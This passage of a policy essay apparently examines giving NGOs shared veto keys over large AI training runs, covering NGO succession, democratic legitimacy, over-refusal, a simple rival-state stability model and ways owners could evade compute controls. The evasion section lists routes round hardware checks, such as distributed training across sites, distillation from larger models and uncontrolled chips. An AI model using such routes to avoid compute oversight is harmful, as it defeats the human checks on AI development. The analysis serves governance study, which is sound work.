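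When an NGO leaves, it should be replaced without lowering the number of signatures required. If the system required only one NGO signature after two of the three had left, a government that wanted easier approvals could harass NGOs until they resigned. If nobody could replace them, departing NGOs could stop all large training runs indefinitely. Each key holder could have an alternate with a separate key, as UNAIDS delegates have alternates, and its constituency could have 30 days to choose a successor. A practice handover would show whether 30 days was enough.

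### Nobody elected the NGO

A veto over AI training would give a great deal of power to an organisation that voters cannot remove. Sastry and colleagues note that sharing control makes it harder for one party to act recklessly, but may concentrate "enormous power" in anyone who holds a veto. Sahoo and Chhawacharia, who favour such vetoes, admit that it is unclear how to identify community representatives or make them legitimate.

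Defenders of the key can answer that the NGO could refuse a run but never start one alone. Unelected auditors and judges can also stop things, but they act under laws passed by elected legislatures, and people can appeal their decisions. A legislature could give a compute key a similar legal basis by listing the grounds for refusal and allowing a court to review refusals.

The government could also keep the power to override a refusal by a public vote. This would answer much of the objection, but it would weaken the key in the case that worries Davidson and colleagues, where the government is part of the danger. A compromise is to let a refusal stand for a month or two before any override. The NGO would have time to warn the public, and a government that wanted the run would have to defend it openly.

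### Refusals could stop useful work

ARCHES warns that parties who shut down their part of a shared system too often will make the whole system useless and not worth sharing. Sastry and colleagues add that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked progress, even towards the goals they were supposed to serve. An NGO that feared blame for a disaster might refuse every run, since few people would blame it for a medical discovery that never happened.

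The damage from a refusal depends on what it stops. *International Security Applications* suggests a fallback that always allows small computations and approved uses, such as running models already known to be safe. Hospitals could then keep using their AI systems while the keyholders argued about a new one. The paper compares this fallback to a bill of rights, though it expects early versions of the technology to have great difficulty providing one. A simpler approach is to apply the veto only to chips used for research and development, not those that serve customers.

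The study also considers whether paralysis might sometimes be acceptable. If AI development could threaten everyone, it should arguably proceed only when all major parties consent. People who think the risk is small will not find this convincing and may consider even a short delay too harmful.

### A rival state might pull ahead

Developers and governments may fear that an NGO's refusal would help a competitor abroad. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

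*International Security Applications* contains a simple model of when two rival states would keep an agreement to restrain AI. Give the value 1 to keeping it. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, p the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and s the chance that the first state to cheat would win. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as zero. Neither state gains by cheating if

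W × (1 − p) × s < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. Fast detection helps because it gives the cheater less time to build a lead.

The model supports keys that apply to both sides, but gives little reassurance to a country that accepts an NGO's veto when its rival does not. The rival could then gain a lead without breaking any agreement. The rival's spies would also have a strong reason to target a mandatory key, because capturing one NGO could let them stop a country's largest runs. The shared veto makes this harder, as does letting a court suspend a key when there is evidence of capture.

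One reply is to have the keys take effect only when the rival accepts comparable checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. Stanger argues that a democracy cannot beat China at centralising power and should rely on pluralism instead. This argument supports involving civil society in AI, but it does not show that a country can safely delay a particular run.

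### Owners can use other machines

A key controls only the hardware that checks for it. When the first controlled chips arrived, almost all the world's compute would still run on uncontrolled ones. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make chips could gradually leave even a strict agreement by producing uncontrolled chips.

Owners might not need new chips. Ansari lists several ways to stay below a compute threshold, such as improving an existing model with a smaller run or training a new model on the outputs of a larger one. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by leading companies' standards, but the method makes it easier to hide a large run by spreading it across many sites. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability,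 so a fixed threshold covers less over time.

The usual answer to evasion is to monitor the chips as well as the runs. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, so registering the chips is feasible. *The Closing Window* would allow only monitored data centres to receive new chips. An owner who wanted to avoid the keys would then have to hide a data centre or obtain unregistered chips, and either would take time and risk discovery. Ansari therefore thinks the hardware should make tampering visible, as nuclear inspections do, because making it impossible is unrealistic.

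Only governments can register chips, inspect factories and punish smugglers. The NGO's key would therefore work only as long as governments kept controlled and uncontrolled machines apart, and those governments would be among the parties the NGO was supposed to check.
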